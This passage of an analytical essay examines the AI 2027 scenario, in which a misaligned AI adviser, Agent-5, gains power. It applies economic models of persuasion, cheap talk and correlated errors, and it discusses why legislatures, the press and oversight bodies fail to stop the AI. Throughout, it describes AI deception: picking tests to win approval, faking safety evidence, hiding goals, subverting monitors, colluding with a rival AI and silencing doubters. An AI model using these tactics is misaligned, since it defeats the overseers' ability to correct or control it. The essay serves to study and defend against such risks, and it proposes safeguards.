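| Change in the gap between people who leaned opposite ways | −0.22 standard deviations | −0.03 (indistinguishable from zero) |

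Without AI, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices about one standard deviation apart. The ordinary chatbot narrowed that gap by about a fifth, and both sides moved toward the middle by similar amounts. The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap almost unchanged.

Flattery therefore affected people's choices by cancelling the moderating effect that the chatbot's information would otherwise have had. It didn't make people more extreme than they would have been on their own. The arguments seem to have mattered more than the compliments, since the share of supporting arguments was the best predictor of how much a chat moderated people's choices and flattering language was the worst.

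On questions with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot also made people more accurate. The more sycophantic one made people more certain of their answers but seems to have improved their accuracy less, though the difference in accuracy wasn't always statistically significant.

Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the results, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart. Only six correctly predicted that it would bring them closer together and that more sycophancy would work against this.

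Users also rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again. The researchers sent the same opening messages to 54 other models, which all favoured the user's side, but less strongly than the chatbot with the extra instruction.

If the Committee had consulted these chatbots before the October vote, and its members had behaved like the participants, the ordinary chatbot would have drawn the two camps closer together and the more sycophantic one would have left them where they were. Leaving them there would be enough for an adviser that already favored the majority's view. A sycophantic adviser can help a leader make a mistake by not giving him the arguments that might have stopped him.

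The experiment is a limited guide to the race ending because the stakes were a few dollars, the chats were short, and the chatbot had no goals of its own. Conlon and Schwardmann think sycophancy may do more harm when a decision touches someone's identity or ego, as a president's belief that he is winning surely does. But the ordinary chatbot had a stronger moderating effect on people who used AI at least weekly, so regular use didn't seem to make them easier to flatter.

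Agent-5 also does far more for an official than a chatbot that calls her plan excellent, because it can make the plan work. The experiment provides little evidence of how grateful or trusting that would make her.

### How well-chosen tests can win approval

An adviser can also change decisions by choosing which evidence people see, without falsifying any of it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report everything he finds. His choices make a conviction more likely even though the judge knows all this and reasons perfectly.

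The same numbers apply to a safety committee that thinks an AI system is 30% likely to be safe and will approve it if that probability reaches 50%. The committee never approves the system without tests, but approves it 30% of the time with a perfect test.

If someone who always wants approval chooses the test, he picks one that every safe system passes and that unsafe systems pass three times in seven. Out of 100 systems, all 30 safe ones pass, and so do 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. Half of the systems that pass are safe, so a pass raises the committee's confidence that a system is safe to exactly 50%, which is enough for it to approve. The committee therefore approves 60% of systems, although it knows that only 30% are safe.

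If *p* is the committee's initial confidence and *t* is the confidence it demands, and *p* is lower than *t*, the highest approval rate that tests can achieve is

*p* / *t*.

A stricter committee is much harder to exploit:

| Confidence the committee demands | Unsafe systems that pass the best test for the persuader | How often the committee approves | Approved systems that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
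| 50% | 43% | 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 14% | 40% | 25% |
| 90% | 5% | 33% | 10% |

Demanding 90% confidence doesn't completely remove the persuader's advantage. Robertson found that the prosecutor still gains when the judge is extremely averse to convicting an innocent person, as long as the prosecutor doesn't underestimate this aversion. If he designed his test for a committee that demanded 50% but it actually demanded 90%, a pass would leave the members only 50% confident, and they would refuse every time. Agent-5 can avoid this mistake because it reads the staff's emails and knows what sort of evidence the Committee would accept.

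The Committee's existing beliefs help Agent-5 even more. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a persuader can gain only if people wouldn't do what he wants anyway. By November the Committee has decided that things are probably fine. If its members are 70% confident of that and require only 50%, they will approve without seeing any tests, and Agent-5's best strategy is to keep them from learning anything new. If they require 90% before letting it into defence work, well-chosen tests could still win approval 78% of the time.

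True claims can also mislead people by answering a different question. Before OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public in 2028, a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) shows that it would always refuse malicious requests from bad actors. *AI 2027* adds in a note, "This one is actually true!" But an AI could refuse such requests and still have dangerous goals of its own, so an official who took the safety case as proof that Agent-5 was safe in general would be wrong.

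### Why faking evidence works only on people who don't expect it

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the persuader can't distort or hide a result once he knows it. Agent-5 violates this assumption in November, when it gives the Committee convincing but false evidence that it is safe.

Faking results is more powerful than choosing tests, provided that nobody suspects it. If unsafe systems always faked a pass on the three-in-seven test, and the committee in the example believed the results were honest, the committee would approve every system instead of 60% of them.

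Suspicion can destroy this advantage. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (2022), a sender commissions a study and sometimes dictates its result, and the receiver can't tell when that has happened. A greater chance that the sender will dictate the result can benefit the receiver and can make the sender's gains drop suddenly.

In the committee example, a committee that demands 50% can accept a pass only if it thinks unsafe systems pass at most three times in seven (about 43%), whether honestly or by cheating. If it thinks an unsafe system has a 20% chance of faking its result, the persuader can offer a stricter test and still win approval 60% of the time. But if it puts that chance above 43%, even an otherwise perfect test can't convince it, and approvals fall from 60% to zero. For a committee that demands 90%, the limit is just under 5%.

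A Committee that demanded 90% and had even modest doubts about who controlled the tests would therefore have refused Agent-5 more autonomy. OpenBrain had good reason for these doubts because Agent-5 had designed much of the system meant to monitor it. But in *AI 2027*, people who suspect trickery sound like conspiracy theorists. In 2028 they point out that superintelligent AI systems wrote the safety cases and that some of their assumptions look subtly wrong. Their opponents reply that the arguments are pretty convincing and that nobody can expect a proof.

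### How much to believe an adviser who wants something else

Much of Agent-5's advice comes with no way to test it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) asked how much someone can learn from a better-informed adviser with different interests. In their model, the adviser in effect reveals only a range that contains the truth. They also show that, in a certain sense, the listener learns more from his advice when their interests are more alike.

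Suppose a general must decide how much to spend on drones. The right amount for the country is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 billion. Agent-5 knows the right amount but always wants him to spend $10 billion more than that.

If the general knows this, he can't trust an exact figure. When Agent-5 says 70, he will suspect that the right amount is 60, but Agent-5 could foresee this and say 80 instead. He can still believe Agent-5 if it only tells him whether the right amount is above or below $30 billion. If it says "below", he spends 15, the middle of that range, and if it says "above", he spends 65. When the right amount is exactly 30, Agent-5 would like him to spend 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. It therefore prefers that he spend 15 whenever the right amount is below 30 and 65 whenever it is above, so it has no reason to lie.

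If the two wanted amounts only $1 billion apart, Agent-5 could credibly distinguish up to seven ranges, but if the gap were $25 billion or more, nothing it said would be credible.

This changes if the general wrongly thinks that he and Agent-5 want the same thing. When the right amount is 60, Agent-5 says 70 and he spends 70, which is exactly what Agent-5 wants. So Agent-5's most valuable lie is the one about its own goals, because officials who believe that lie will also believe its other claims.

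In this example, a general who trusts Agent-5 completely overspends by at most $10 billion, while one who recognises the bias and relies only on the credible ranges is typically off by about $18 billion, because he has much less information. With no adviser at all, he would be off by about $29 billion. Following a slightly biased expert's advice outright can therefore be sensible, even for someone who knows about the bias.

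An official who noticed that Agent-5 slightly favored larger budgets might reasonably keep following its advice. But she would be wrong to assume that its interests differ only slightly from hers on every subject. Their interests may nearly match on how to build a drone, but they are directly opposed on whether humans should be able to switch Agent-5 off, so its advice on that question is useless to her.

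Agent-5 can also deceive officials by leaving things out. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts research on people who can lie freely, a tradition that Crawford and Sobel started, with research on people who can withhold information but can't lie. Agent-5 both lies and withholds information. It can invent evidence about its own mind because hardly anyone else understands it, but on subjects that officials know something about, playing down the arguments it dislikes is safer. Officials could treat a missing argument as a warning sign, but only if they knew that a loyal adviser would have mentioned it.

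### A loyal adviser who looks much the same

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, leaders also come to depend on a superintelligent adviser, but this one is loyal to them. In this ending, the Committee votes 6–4 in October 2027 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate, brings in several dozen outside researchers, catches Agent-4 lying and shuts it down. It then builds Safer-1, which has to reason in English that humans can read. Safer-1 is misaligned too, but it can't plot without someone noticing. Researchers study where its thoughts go wrong and use what they learn to develop Safer-2, which has the goals they intended. Safer-3 follows, and then the superintelligent Safer-4 in April 2028.

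Well before that, leaders start deferring to AI systems. In February 2028, OpenBrain's chief executive runs most of his decisions by Safer-3, and the President asks it about geopolitics. Safer-3 keeps full reports ready on the 100 questions they are most likely to ask. At a summit with China in June, some American delegates wear earpieces so Safer-4 can advise them. The AI systems steer the negotiations while the humans go through the formalities.

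An official in 2028 would struggle to tell from what she saw whether she was in the race ending or the slowdown ending. *AI 2027* uses almost identical sentences to describe how Agent-5 and Safer-4 handle mass job losses. In both endings, AI systems write much of the evidence for their own safety. OpenBrain's researchers disagree about whether Safer-4 is loyal, and they know that if it isn't, they won't find out until it is too late.

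The one visible difference in the advice is that Safer-3 is open about its own dangers. When asked for the most dangerous thing it could do, it describes something that would probably destroy the biosphere. It also presents the President with three strategies, including a compromise with China, and believes that more time would reduce the risk of losing control of its successors. The President decides to race anyway, so a loyal adviser doesn't stop leaders from acting on dangerous wishes.

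Officials could watch whether an adviser ever gives them good reasons to limit its power. Agent-5 seems to play such reasons down. But a patient enemy could recommend a few limits that barely restrict it, just as it would tell the truth for years. Officials would be safer discounting any recommendation that gives the adviser more power, whatever reasons come with it, though this would also mean rejecting some good advice from a loyal adviser.

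The Chinese side of the same summit shows how hard it is to check whether an AI is trustworthy. China's leaders didn't fully trust their AI system at first, but its successor, DeepCent-2, has proved useful and produced a great deal of evidence that it is trustworthy. The Americans warn them that it is probably misaligned and offer tests designed by Safer-4. The Chinese have older AI systems build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans then ask how long DeepCent-2 has been in charge of security at the datacentres where the tests ran. They fail to convince the Chinese, partly because the Chinese suspect a trick.

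In July 2028 the two AI systems make a secret deal. Safer-4 describes it accurately to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells China's leaders about a decoy peace treaty. Both governments think their adviser has served them well, but only the White House is right. Around 2030 the Chinese government falls in a coup that its AI system helped to plan.

The Americans have better grounds for trust because of how OpenBrain built Safer-4. Researchers read the thoughts of its early predecessors while those thoughts were still understandable. But this evidence is weaker for each later system. If researchers were 95% sure that Safer-2 was loyal, and each of the next two systems had a 90% chance of inheriting that loyalty, they should be only about 77% sure that Safer-4 is loyal.

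An AI that is loyal to leaders may still deceive everyone else. When OpenBrain releases a smaller version of Safer-4, it secretly instructs the model to improve public opinion of AI. An appendix to *AI 2027* warns that an AI system could give its master's rivals advice that seems helpful but is secretly designed to harm them. The Committee guards against this by letting every member read the logs of everyone's conversations with the most powerful models. A senator outside the Committee lacks this protection, and a loyal Safer-4 might be as dangerous to her as Agent-5.

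### When service stops being enough

A reader can find where Agent-5 needs deception by imagining that officials knew its real goal before each decision. In the October vote, the majority was unsure what the warning signs meant, but it voted as it did in large part because it wanted to stay ahead of China.

In November the members have to decide how much autonomy to give Agent-5, and serving their wishes is no longer enough for it to gain control. However much they want to win, hardly any would knowingly give control of power plants, cyberattacks and weapons research to a system whose only purpose is to gather power for another AI system, so Agent-5 has to hide its goal from this point on.

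Agent-5 might need to lie very little at first to hide its misalignment. Most of the Committee isn't asking hard questions, and a confident majority might approve if Agent-5 did excellent work and kept quiet about itself. But the worried researchers at OpenBrain keep looking for ways to detect misalignment, and one good test could expose Agent-5 and undo its gains. The false evidence protects Agent-5 from these researchers, and producing it takes great technical skill but not much charm.

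After that, one false belief, that Agent-5 is loyal, gives officials sensible reasons to let it build factories, manage the loss of jobs and design weapons. Its slanted advice probably speeds up its rise, but for most of 2028 it can gain power while giving leaders much of what they ask for.

Agent-5 can no longer give leaders what they want when Consensus-1 is designed in 2029. Both governments want the new system to serve everyone, but that would require Agent-5 to give up its own goal, so it helps design a system that only appears to serve everyone. By then, the officials could do little about the fraud even if they discovered it.

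## What is lost when one AI system advises every official

Rulers have often kept several advisers so that they could compare what they said. By mid-2028 in *AI 2027*, a president who doubts something Agent-5 has told him can still ask his defence secretary, a general and a senator, but they will probably agree with Agent-5 because they have asked it too. Their answers all come from copies of one system with a shared memory.

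### Why five copies are no better than one

Suppose an official asks five advisers a yes-or-no question. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority is then right about 94% of the time (all five are right 32.8% of the time, exactly four 41.0%, and exactly three 20.5%). If the five are instead copies of one such adviser and always give the same answer, the majority is right only 80% of the time.

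Agreement among copies is also much weaker evidence than agreement among independent advisers. Suppose yes and no seem equally likely beforehand, and each adviser is right 80% of the time. If five independent advisers all say yes, the odds that they are right are 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1. If the five are copies that always give the same answer, the odds are still 4 to 1, so an official who mistakes them for independent advisers will be far too confident.

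Most groups of advisers fall somewhere in between. Let *ρ* be the correlation between any two advisers' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If each adviser's error has variance *σ*², the average of *n* advisers' errors has variance

*σ*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*.

With independent advisers it would be *σ*² / *n*. The group is therefore worth only as much as

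*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent advisers. If *n* is 10 and *ρ* is 0.5, that is 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8.

| Correlation of errors (*ρ*) | What 10 advisers are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 |

Adding more advisers barely helps once their errors are strongly correlated. If *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the effective number of independent advisers can never exceed 1 / *ρ*, so a million advisers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two independent ones.

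A single adviser can still be the best choice. If Agent-5 is right 99% of the time, an official does better by asking only Agent-5 than by polling five people who are each right 80% of the time. On ordinary questions, the officials in the race ending may lose nothing if they all use it.

When Agent-5 advises all the officials, they lose the independent reviews that could reveal it is deliberately misleading them. If ten human advisers independently reviewed a plan and each had a 20% chance of noticing a hidden flaw, there would be an 89% chance that at least one noticed it. If Agent-5 had planted the flaw and its copies did all ten reviews, none of them would report it.

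### A broker who knows what everyone wants

When Agent-5 tells an official what "Senator X" wants, it is brokering a favour, as a good chief of staff does. But Agent-5 also advises the senator, so unlike a chief of staff, it doesn't have to guess what the senator would settle for.

Suppose the official and the senator could agree to support each other's bills, which would be worth 6 points to each of them. A second deal would also waive inspections at one of OpenBrain's datacentres. It would be worth only 5 points to each of them, but a lot to Agent-5. Both politicians prefer the second deal to no deal, so if Agent-5 proposes only that one, they will probably accept it. They won't find the better deal unless they discuss it without Agent-5.

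Agent-5 represents every side of every negotiation, which lawyers generally can't do because of the conflict of interest. Among 100 powerful people, 4,950 pairs might make a deal. That is far too many for a human go-between to follow, but easy for 400,000 linked copies of Agent-5.

Officials would often benefit from this brokering. Many good bargains fail because each side hides how much it would concede. By the end of 2027, politics in the scenario has become friendlier and less partisan. *AI 2027* doesn't explain why, but a broker who knows everyone's real position could have that effect.

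The same knowledge could help Agent-5 prevent opposition. Suppose six of the Oversight Committee's ten members privately doubt Agent-5, but each will speak up only if enough others agree. When several of them ask Agent-5 how their colleagues feel, it learns that a majority doubts it, which none of the six knows. It can then keep them quiet by telling each of them that the others seem content.

### When rival advisers tell the truth

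In Crawford and Sobel's model, a biased adviser can credibly reveal only a rough range. In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan studied a decision-maker who hears two biased experts in turn. If both lean the same way, she does no better than by consulting only the less biased one. If they lean opposite ways, hearing both always helps, and letting them rebut each other can lead them to reveal the whole truth.

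A simpler set-up than theirs shows why opposed interests help. Suppose the right amount to spend on drones is $60 billion. One adviser wants to spend $10 billion more than the right amount, and another wants to spend $10 billion less. A general asks them separately what the right amount is and warns that if their answers differ he will cancel the programme, which both would hate. They could get away with a lie only by telling the same one, but any figure above $60 billion is worse than the truth for the adviser who wants to spend less, and any figure below it is worse for the adviser who wants to spend more.

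If one adviser instead wants $10 billion more and the other wants $25 billion more, both prefer $70 billion to $60 billion. They can agree to say $70 billion, and the general will take their agreement as confirmation.

Advisers can also check each other when a decision has several parts. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that a decision-maker can then usually learn the whole truth from two experts, even if both are extremely biased, as long as their biases point in different directions. Suppose a general is deciding how many drones to build and where to build them. An arms manufacturer wants as many drones as possible but doesn't care where they are built, while a governor wants the factory in his state but doesn't care how many drones it makes. The general can ask the governor how many to build and the manufacturer where to build them.

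Neither result suggests that consulting several copies of Agent-5 would help, because their biases are identical. A rival AI system with different goals would be more useful. The general might learn the truth about drones by consulting both Agent-5 and the rival, but the two systems would probably share a bias on whether humans should be able to switch AI systems off.

These models also assume that the advisers don't make side deals. In the drone example, the adviser who wants a smaller budget might support the other adviser's lie about drones in exchange for support for a lie of his own on an issue he cares about more. A skilled broker of favours would be good at arranging such trades.

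### How often different models make the same mistakes

Research on current AI models suggests that if a government consulted models from several companies, their advice would be less independent than it might expect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how more than 350 models answered multiple-choice questions and rated job applicants. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

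Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Officials would naturally want to consult the best models, and those tend to make similar errors.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Every ministry could similarly reject the same policy idea if all their models rated it poorly.

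Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula for the effective number of advisers to nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, about as often as the best single model. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time.

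When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike, and more sophisticated ways of combining their votes barely helped. Coming from different companies was also a poor sign that two models were independent, since each of the three most similar pairs combined models from two companies.

Some of this similarity may come from the ambiguity of many of the questions, for which the answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people had chosen. But even on the questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Kohli estimated that groups of ten humans would be equivalent to about 4 to 6, so people's errors are correlated too, though less than the models' were.

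A larger panel did little better. Using Kohli's method of counting right and wrong answers, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 models were worth only about 2.0 to 2.2 votes. Other measures gave higher numbers, up to 6.5, because models can be wrong in different directions. Those differences could matter to an official who wants a range of views rather than a vote.

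Li and colleagues also found that replacing at most two members of a five- or seven-model panel raised one measure of its effective size by 25–56% and slightly improved its accuracy. The removed models were among the six most accurate in the pool, while their replacements ranked 15th or lower. Someone choosing a panel of advisers should therefore consider how much their mistakes differ, as well as how often they make them.

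The same problem appears in legal questions that officials might ask. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

None of these studies measured whether models would deceive people in the same way, and two models can share a mistake about Colombian law without sharing a goal. But if companies train their models by similar methods on similar data, a flaw that gives one model unwanted goals could easily affect the others. The researcher Abram Demski makes this point when discussing how AI 2027 would change if there were many leading companies.

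### Buterin's proposal for a second adviser

That discussion followed a July 2025 reply to AI 2027 by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the reply with comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Buterin accepts the scenario's fast progress for the sake of argument. His main objection is that the leading AI in the scenario gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve.

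Much of Buterin's essay concerns defences against bioweapons and hacking, but he also proposes protecting people from persuasion by giving them AI systems that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. An official facing a superintelligent persuader would then have help from an AI analyst that was only slightly less intelligent. Buterin admits it would be very hard to give everyone such an analyst in time. He thinks it might be enough to give one to the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions, many of whom already consult several AI systems.

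Kokotajlo answers that nobody in the race ending could supply the analyst. In that ending, humanity never learns how to make AI loyal to anyone. No American rival has a trustworthy system that is nearly as capable as OpenBrain's. DeepCent's system is misaligned too, and American leaders wouldn't trust it anyway. Kokotajlo imagines that in 2028 the leading companies buy, join with or crush their competitors, though *AI 2027* doesn't say this about the race ending.

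Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that relying on a single dominant AI is dangerous. They disagree mostly about how many capable companies there will be and whether any of them will solve alignment. Kokotajlo would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the lead, but he expects that making an AI system trustworthy would delay a company for longer than that.

*AI 2027* itself suggests that a weaker analyst could be of some use. Before Agent-5 exists, OpenBrain's older models read most of Agent-4's research, understand part of it and flag some of its lies as suspicious. The safety team writes urgent memos, but the company ignores them. An analyst like Buterin's would likewise be no help to an official who was too busy or too pleased with Agent-5 to listen to it.

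Officials might also get something like a second opinion from the same AI system by keeping its copies from communicating. In the slowdown ending, researchers isolate versions of Agent-4 saved in different weeks and ask them the same questions about its research. All of them claim the research is too complicated for humans to understand, which is the simplest lie to settle on without talking. When the researchers ask for details, the copies contradict each other.

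This works partly because the researchers are experts in the subject and keep asking questions. A Cabinet member probably couldn't do it. Agent-5 could also prepare its copies for such questions in advance, though preparing them for every question would be harder.

Tom Davidson, another researcher in the discussion, suggests that OpenBrain's staff ask an AI system for the 50 best ways to defend people against a dangerous AI, and ask outside human experts for their own list. If the experts listed an excellent idea that the AI had left out, that would be a warning sign. Kokotajlo doubts that people would agree on what the omission meant. He points out that OpenAI hasn't adopted the best ideas for making its leaders more accountable, and people still don't agree that the company is evil. He accepts that the test would mean more if everyone at OpenBrain already distrusted the system, but in the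 race ending OpenBrain's leaders trust it.

### What happens when one rival AI is loyal

In 2026 a researcher working with the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, wrote a scenario in which OpenBrain has more competition. Its two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only a month behind at the start of 2027. They merge in October, and their AI system, Elara-3, turns out to be loyal.

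The President then gets the second opinion that he lacks in the race ending. He orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other. Elara-3 grows more confident that Agent-4 is misaligned, but Agent-4 has already deleted the most incriminating records. Agent-4 also points to suspicious moments in Elara-3's reasoning. Human scientists find the results ambiguous but conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned, and the President orders OpenBrain to shut it down.

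Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and allies itself with China's leading AI. It later makes itself available to governments around the world and tells their leaders that America shut it down for refusing to help dominate them. More than a dozen countries begin using it. Each government again depends on an adviser with its own goals, although there are now several advisers.

In December the two misaligned systems offer Elara-3 a deal to leave Earth alone in exchange for three-quarters of the rest of the universe. Elara-3 reports the whole conversation to the White House, which accepts because war seems worse. The other governments' advisers tell them only about an arms control treaty.

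Humanity survives, a much better outcome than in the race ending. Competition is one reason, but the scenario also assumes that alignment is slightly easier and the American government more competent. It shows how one loyal adviser could help, without estimating how likely a competitive race is to produce one.

### Whether rival AIs would work together against humans

In the race ending, China's AI system, DeepCent-2, understands what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. The two systems side with each other against humans, even though DeepCent-2 has every reason to expose its rival and Chinese leaders would welcome the news that America's AI was plotting against its owners. So an American general who compared Agent-5's warnings about Chinese weapons with intercepted Chinese plans would find that they matched.

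*AI 2027* explains in an appendix how a joint successor such as Consensus-1 lets the two AI systems make an agreement without having to believe each other's promises. The successor carries out the agreement as it gradually replaces them both. If one side broke the agreement when the replacement was 30% complete, it would have to fight 30% of its own infrastructure as well as its rival.

Davidson thinks this kind of collusion is less certain than it looks, because it can fail if just one system betrays the others, and humans can offer a reward for doing so. Humans also have courts and other institutions that make their promises credible, whereas an AI planning a coup is showing its allies that it breaks promises. Some AI systems might also accept a modest reward if additional resources were worth little to them.

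Lukas Finnveden, who argued with him, agrees that humans should try to make such deals but expects them to offer too little. He thinks it is less than 50% likely that they would offer a large share of future resources, even if that would prevent a takeover. Humans might also be unable to tell which AI's accusations were true, as nearly happens with Elara-3 and Agent-4. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, doubts that a deal with a superintelligence could work, because humans couldn't enforce it or check that it was genuine.

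The number of AI systems matters less than whether they would make the same choice. Suppose each system has a 30% chance of exposing a plot. If they decide independently, the plot stays secret 34% of the time with three systems and 3% of the time with ten. If similar training leads them all to make the same decision, it stays secret 70% of the time however many there are. The studies of current models give some reason to worry that similar training could have this effect, but nobody has measured it in systems that have their own goals and could gain from a plot.

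### Safeguards for AI political advisers

*AI 2027* proposes three safeguards for AI political advisers in its appendix on power grabs:

- AI systems should have transparent principles for choosing what advice they give.
- Broad groups should share certain capabilities, so that no person or faction has much better AI than everyone else.
- Only people working under the watch of many others, who have AI assistants of their own, should be able to use particularly powerful capabilities.

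These proposals are meant to stop a person from using an obedient AI to seize power, and they do less against an AI that tries to take power for itself.

Published principles would let officials see what an adviser is supposed to do, but OpenBrain already has such a document, and Agent-4 breaks its honesty rules every day. Outsiders would have to test the adviser, for instance by asking the same question on behalf of senators from both parties and comparing the answers. That might catch an adviser that favoured one party, but it wouldn't catch Agent-5 giving both parties the same self-serving advice.

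Sharing capabilities could make things worse if the shared adviser is Agent-5. Sharing stops a president from keeping the best adviser for himself, and it is fair to everyone if that adviser is loyal to its users. But it may also mean that the president's opponents use Agent-5 too, and they would then lose the independent advice that might have led them to object.

Monitoring by many people is more promising, provided that their AI assistants are independent of the system they monitor. In the race ending, older models do most of the monitoring because they are cheaper than Agent-3 and Agent-4, but they are much less capable than the models they monitor. It would be better to include an assistant that a different company had trained in a different way, even if it was less accurate. Officials wouldn't have to give its opinion the same weight as Agent-5's, but they could order an independent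 review whenever it advised against giving Agent-5 more power.

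## Why Congress, the courts, the press and overseers fail to stop Agent-5

Even if officials never order an independent review of Agent-5, others could force one on them. Congress can demand documents and witnesses, judges can halt projects, newspapers can publish leaks, and voters can replace the President. In October 2027 some of these checks work well. By mid-2028 none of them hinders Agent-5, and *AI 2027* explains this failure much better for some institutions than for others.

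### What each institution does in the story

The press does better than Congress, the courts or the overseers. In May 2027, new security rules push some AI safety sympathisers, seen as potential whistleblowers, out of OpenBrain. In October someone leaks the safety team's memo anyway, and the New York Times reports that a secret OpenBrain AI is out of control. The race ending describes no further investigative reporting. From December, people in the media can choose from a growing range of software that Agent-5 designed.

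After the leak, the technology industry and the intelligence agencies argue that America is in an arms race and has to win it, but legislators aren't convinced. Many, especially in the opposition party, say that stopping AI is their top priority. Congress subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the safety team, but *AI 2027* doesn't describe their testimony. In December the most powerful members of Congress gain access to Agent-5, and Congress as a body plays no further part in the race ending.

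The White House responds to the leak by creating the Oversight Committee. The administration tells the public that OpenBrain used to be out of control but that the government has now established the necessary oversight. This probably gives worried legislators a reason to wait. But company leaders sit on the Committee, and Agent-5 gives it false evidence.

Only about ten researchers on OpenBrain's safety team work on aligning its most advanced systems. After losing the vote, they keep looking for ways to catch misalignment, but *AI 2027* gives them "no recourse" except to hope that the fixes worked. That seems too pessimistic, since Congress has just subpoenaed some of them. A researcher could tell a committee, in a closed session if necessary, that Agent-4 got better at safety research when her team added noise to it.

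In July, OpenBrain's American rivals try to stop it by pushing for immediate regulation. They are too late, because OpenBrain already has the President's support. They also have an obvious interest in slowing OpenBrain down.

America's allies know little before the leak. OpenBrain had agreed to let Britain's AI Safety Institute see its models before deployment, but it counts only public releases as deployment, so in May Britain still does not know about the models OpenBrain uses internally. In August the White House gives its closest intelligence allies, including Britain, limited access to some copies of Agent-3. After the leak, the allies realise they have been looking at obsolete systems. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join in, but this does not change the President's mind.

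America's friends may have more power than they use in the story. In August 2027 the Taiwanese company TSMC still makes more than 80% of American AI chips. If Taiwan stopped selling them, Agent-5 would grow more slowly, though the chips OpenBrain already had would keep working. Taiwan would also defy the country it relies on for protection against China.

In July, 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove. In October, 20% name AI as the country's most important problem, and in November most support negotiating with China. But by the end of December, the national mood is incredibly optimistic.

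Courts, inspectors general and elections don't appear in the race ending. Inspectors general are watchdogs inside American government departments, and the Pentagon's inspector general could have examined the department's contract with OpenBrain. The story runs past November 2028, when Americans are due to elect a president, without mentioning a vote.

In the slowdown ending, the Oversight Committee expects Congress, the public and the courts to react badly if it decides who wins the election, which is one reason it gives both parties the same help from AI. The opposition candidate argues that Congress should control the AI systems. The Vice President replies that Congress would be much too slow, which satisfies most voters.

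Public pressure and the members' own fears also lead the Committee to vote 6–4 to slow down in that ending. The leak would have had the same result in the race ending if two members of the majority had switched sides.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists have long argued about whether legislators can control experts who know more than they do. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) reports that some scholars assume expert officials will systematically mislead legislators, so that delegating power to them amounts to giving it up, while others think legislators' extensive oversight prevents this.

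*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two kinds of oversight. In a police patrol, Congress inspects a sample of what government agencies do, looking for problems. With a fire alarm, it sets up rules that let outsiders complain and waits for complaints. Similarly, a city could send inspectors to restaurant kitchens or set up a phone line for customers who got food poisoning.

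McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly prefers fire alarms because they take less work and complaints show it where to look. Agencies may also behave better because they know someone could complain. Congress may therefore have more control over agencies than its apparent inactivity suggests.

Police-patrol oversight, or routine inspection, fails in the race ending because inspectors can't understand what they inspect. As early as April 2027, people need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one day. In November they can still read all of Agent-5's code, but they can't understand it. By mid-2028 Agent-5 has completely subverted the system that is supposed to monitor it.

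An auditor who can't follow Agent-5's code can still find out who is able to cut the power to its datacentres, and whether they have practised doing it. In August 2027 the government and OpenBrain agree to have an emergency system for shutting down datacentres where anyone detects something suspicious, but no one in the race ending asks whether it would work against Agent-5.

Inspections also achieve little if nobody acts on the results. In July, outside evaluators find that a smaller version of Agent-3 could give amateurs frighteningly good help with bioweapons. OpenBrain releases it a week later, relying on safeguards that stop the public from getting that help.

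Fire-alarm oversight has a different problem, because it depends on people noticing harm and complaining. People living near a polluting factory can smell the smoke, and a family that unfairly loses a benefit knows it has less money. But Agent-5's disloyalty doesn't visibly hurt anyone for years, and most of the people best placed to complain are pleased with what it does for them.

### Why nobody believes the critics

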